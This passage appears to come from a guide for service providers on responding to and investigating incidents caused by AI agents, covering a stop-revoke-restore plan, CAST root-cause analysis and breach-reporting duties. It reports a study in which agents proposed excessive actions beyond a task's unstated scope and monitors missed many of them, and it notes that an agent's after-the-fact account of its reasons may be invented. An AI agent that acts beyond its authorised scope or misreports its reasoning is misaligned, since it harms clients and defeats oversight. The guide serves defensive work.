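For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule that the action broke was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which files or systems the task covered, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked 2% to 3% of permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so a client's own wording will probably work less well. Because a monitor can't check an action against an unstated limit, it still seems worth writing down what each task covers and adding this to the log.

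Given this evidence, a provider shouldn't promise a client any particular detection rate. It can measure its own service by recording what share of alerts are real and how long each alert takes to reach a person. It can also plant harmless test incidents and count how many its staff notice.

### The response, step by step

Suppose the support agent has started emailing invoices to the wrong people. The provider should work through the following steps, although two people can often do consecutive steps at the same time.

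1. **Stop the agent and anything it started.** This includes other agents, scheduled jobs and emails waiting to go out. It is better to pause the agent than delete it, because deletion may destroy its memory.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** A thief with a copied token can carry on after the agent stops. The provider should also replace any other credentials the agent could read, then confirm with a harmless request that the old ones no longer work.
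3. **Preserve the records.** These include the logs, the text the agent received, its memory, instructions and settings. The provider should ask vendors straight away to keep theirs, since some delete records on a schedule.
4. **Find every system it touched.** The access diagram shows where to look, and the logs of the receiving systems show what happened there. Credentials that the agent found along the way may lead to systems outside the diagram.
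5. **Restore the data.** The client needs a copy from before the first harmful action, and has to check everything added since. It should fix the cause first if it can, or the damage may recur.
6. **Tell those affected.** Customers whose bank details have leaked need to know before the client has finished restoring its systems.
7. **Decide whether the agent returns.** Its owner should make this decision after the provider has repeated the relevant tests. An agent that does return should start with less access.

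Part of the first step can be automated. The agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Many alerts are false alarms, so a rule that only stops the agent from sending messages or making payments will disrupt the business less than one that shuts the agent down.

An attack and an accident need the same steps in the same order, but the work within them differs.

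| Step | After an attack | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Also stop agents that read the same content or use the same component | Also stop agents with the same instructions or settings |
| Revoke | Replace every credential the attacker could have seen | Suspend the agent's access; wider replacement is usually unnecessary |
| Preserve | Keep the hostile message or file in isolation, as possible evidence for the police | Keep the request and a record of what the agent was told about the system |
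| Find | Look for new accounts and other ways back in | Look for later actions that relied on the error |
| Restore | Use a copy from before the attacker got in | Reverse the agent's own changes where possible |
| Return | Only after closing the way in | Only after changing the permission, instruction or check that allowed it |

The provider should treat the incident as an attack until the cause is known. If it turns out to be an accident, the client will have lost some hours of service and replaced some tokens unnecessarily. If the provider wrongly assumes an accident, an attacker may keep their access.

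A token used from an unfamiliar address suggests theft, and text that tells the agent to do something its user never requested suggests prompt injection. If the records are complete and contain neither, and the harmful action follows from an ordinary request, a mistake is more likely. Early statements to customers should describe what happened without stating a cause, because first accounts often change, as Binance's did within four days.

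Somebody also has to do the agent's work in the meantime. AWS warns in its guidance on agents that staff may no longer have the skills to take over when agents fail. The client can check this by having staff handle the work without the agent for a morning every few months.

### Investigating with CAST

To decide what to change after the wrong payment, the client needs a fuller explanation than "the agent made a mistake." The agencies recommend investigating with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), the counterpart of STPA for harm that has already happened. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that both methods use the same kind of diagram, so a client that already has one can begin a CAST investigation quickly.

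Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, separates three levels of cause. The lowest level is the events, such as money going to the wrong supplier. The middle level is the conditions that produced those events, such as a lookup that returned one of two matches without warning. The top level is the weaknesses in management and design that let those conditions exist, such as nobody being responsible for the whole payment process. Leveson argues that correcting the top level prevents the most accidents, because the same weaknesses contribute to many different losses.

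The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* apply the method to a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, where a Comair flight took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. No part of the aircraft had failed. The CAST analysis went beyond pilot error and examined why the pilots' actions had made sense to them. Their airport chart didn't match the route, which had changed during construction work. The airport had faxed the airline a notice about the work, but it wasn't in the crew's flight papers. One air traffic controller was doing two jobs and didn't check where the aircraft was.

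For each person or component, the investigator records what it was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, what wrong information it relied on, and the circumstances. Here is a shortened version for the wrong payment, with invented details.

| Part of the system | Responsibility | What went wrong | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Include every necessary check | It requested no check on the supplier | Its instructions assumed that supplier names were unique |
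| Retrieval agent | Find the right supplier | It passed on one of two matches | Its search tool gave no warning about similar names |
| Execution agent | Pay only verified accounts | It paid the wrong one | It had no way to tell whether anyone had verified the details |
| Finance manager | Keep the supplier list accurate | Confusing entries stayed on the list | The monthly report covered late payments but not wrong ones |
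| Provider | Assess how the agents work together | It tested each one separately | The agreed scope listed them as separate products |

This suggests several fixes that don't need a better model. The company could give each supplier a unique number, have the payment service compare the account with the one on the invoice, and add wrong payments to the monthly report. The provider could change how it scopes its assessments.

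Ezell and colleagues divide the agent's part further into system factors, such as poor instructions, contextual factors, such as a misleading web page, and errors in how the agent processed what it received. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a practical reason for making these distinctions. A report that ends at "the chatbot hallucinated" could omit the underlying cause, such as poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or flawed instructions, and each needs a different remedy.

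An investigator using CAST can interview a pilot, but a model's later account of its reasons may be invented. Reasoning recorded at the time is better evidence, though it too may be incomplete. CAST also avoids assigning blame so that people will speak openly, while courts and insurers want to know who did what. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes using the same protected record for both purposes. A client could do this by writing one report on the causes of the incident and another on who was responsible, and should get legal advice early on whether it might have to disclose the first.

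The examples in Leveson and the lecture notes come from aviation and heavy industry, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still at an early stage. A full investigation makes sense for serious losses and for near misses that could have been serious, but it would be excessive for one misdirected refund.

### Reporting duties

Most reporting duties depend on the effect of an incident, so the client may have to report before it knows whether anyone attacked it. Under the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or disclosure, so an agent can cause one by emailing an invoice to the wrong customer. The client must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the client must also tell the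 people affected without undue delay.

After a significant incident, providers covered by the EU's NIS2 Directive must first send the 24-hour early warning described earlier. Where relevant, the warning must indicate whether the provider suspects a malicious or unlawful act. If the provider doesn't know yet, it is better to write "unknown, under investigation" than to guess. The final report must include the likely root cause, which a CAST investigation can identify. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add similar duties, but they aren't yet in force.

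Every US state has its own law on notifying people about data breaches, and the deadlines vary. Clients in regulated industries such as banking may have shorter deadlines, and contracts and insurance policies often add their own. The provider should list each client's deadlines in advance, with the name of the person who will send each notice.

### Preparing for incidents at many clients

A provider that runs the same agent for forty clients could have forty incidents at once. If stopping the agent and revoking its tokens takes 20 minutes per client, one employee would need more than 13 hours to finish all forty. The provider therefore needs a tested way to pause the agent everywhere at once. It also needs separate credentials for each client, so that it can cut off the agent's access to one client without disrupting the others.

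Each client should give the provider a contact who answers at night. The provider should agree with its clients on the order in which it will help them, because it won't have enough staff to help everyone at once. Clients whose agents can move money or delete data would reasonably come first. A client that expects immediate help regardless of that order should pay for dedicated staff.

When one client has an incident, the provider should check its other clients for the same component, instructions or hostile sender. To do this, it needs an up-to-date list of what each client runs. It also needs contracts that let it warn clients without identifying the one affected. Logs should be in the same format for every client but stored separately, so that an investigator working for one client can't read another's mail.

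The provider also needs a response plan for its own agents. If one of them causes the incident, the provider will be investigating itself, so clients should know in advance which outside firm will take over. The provider also has to be able to work without its agents, since it may have to switch them off when it has the most alerts to sort.

UK government advice carried by New Business says that response plans should cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control. A provider could rehearse each of these once a year. In one rehearsal, staff should not learn the cause until the end, so that they practise revoking tokens and writing the first notices without knowing whether a thief or a badly worded instruction caused the incident.
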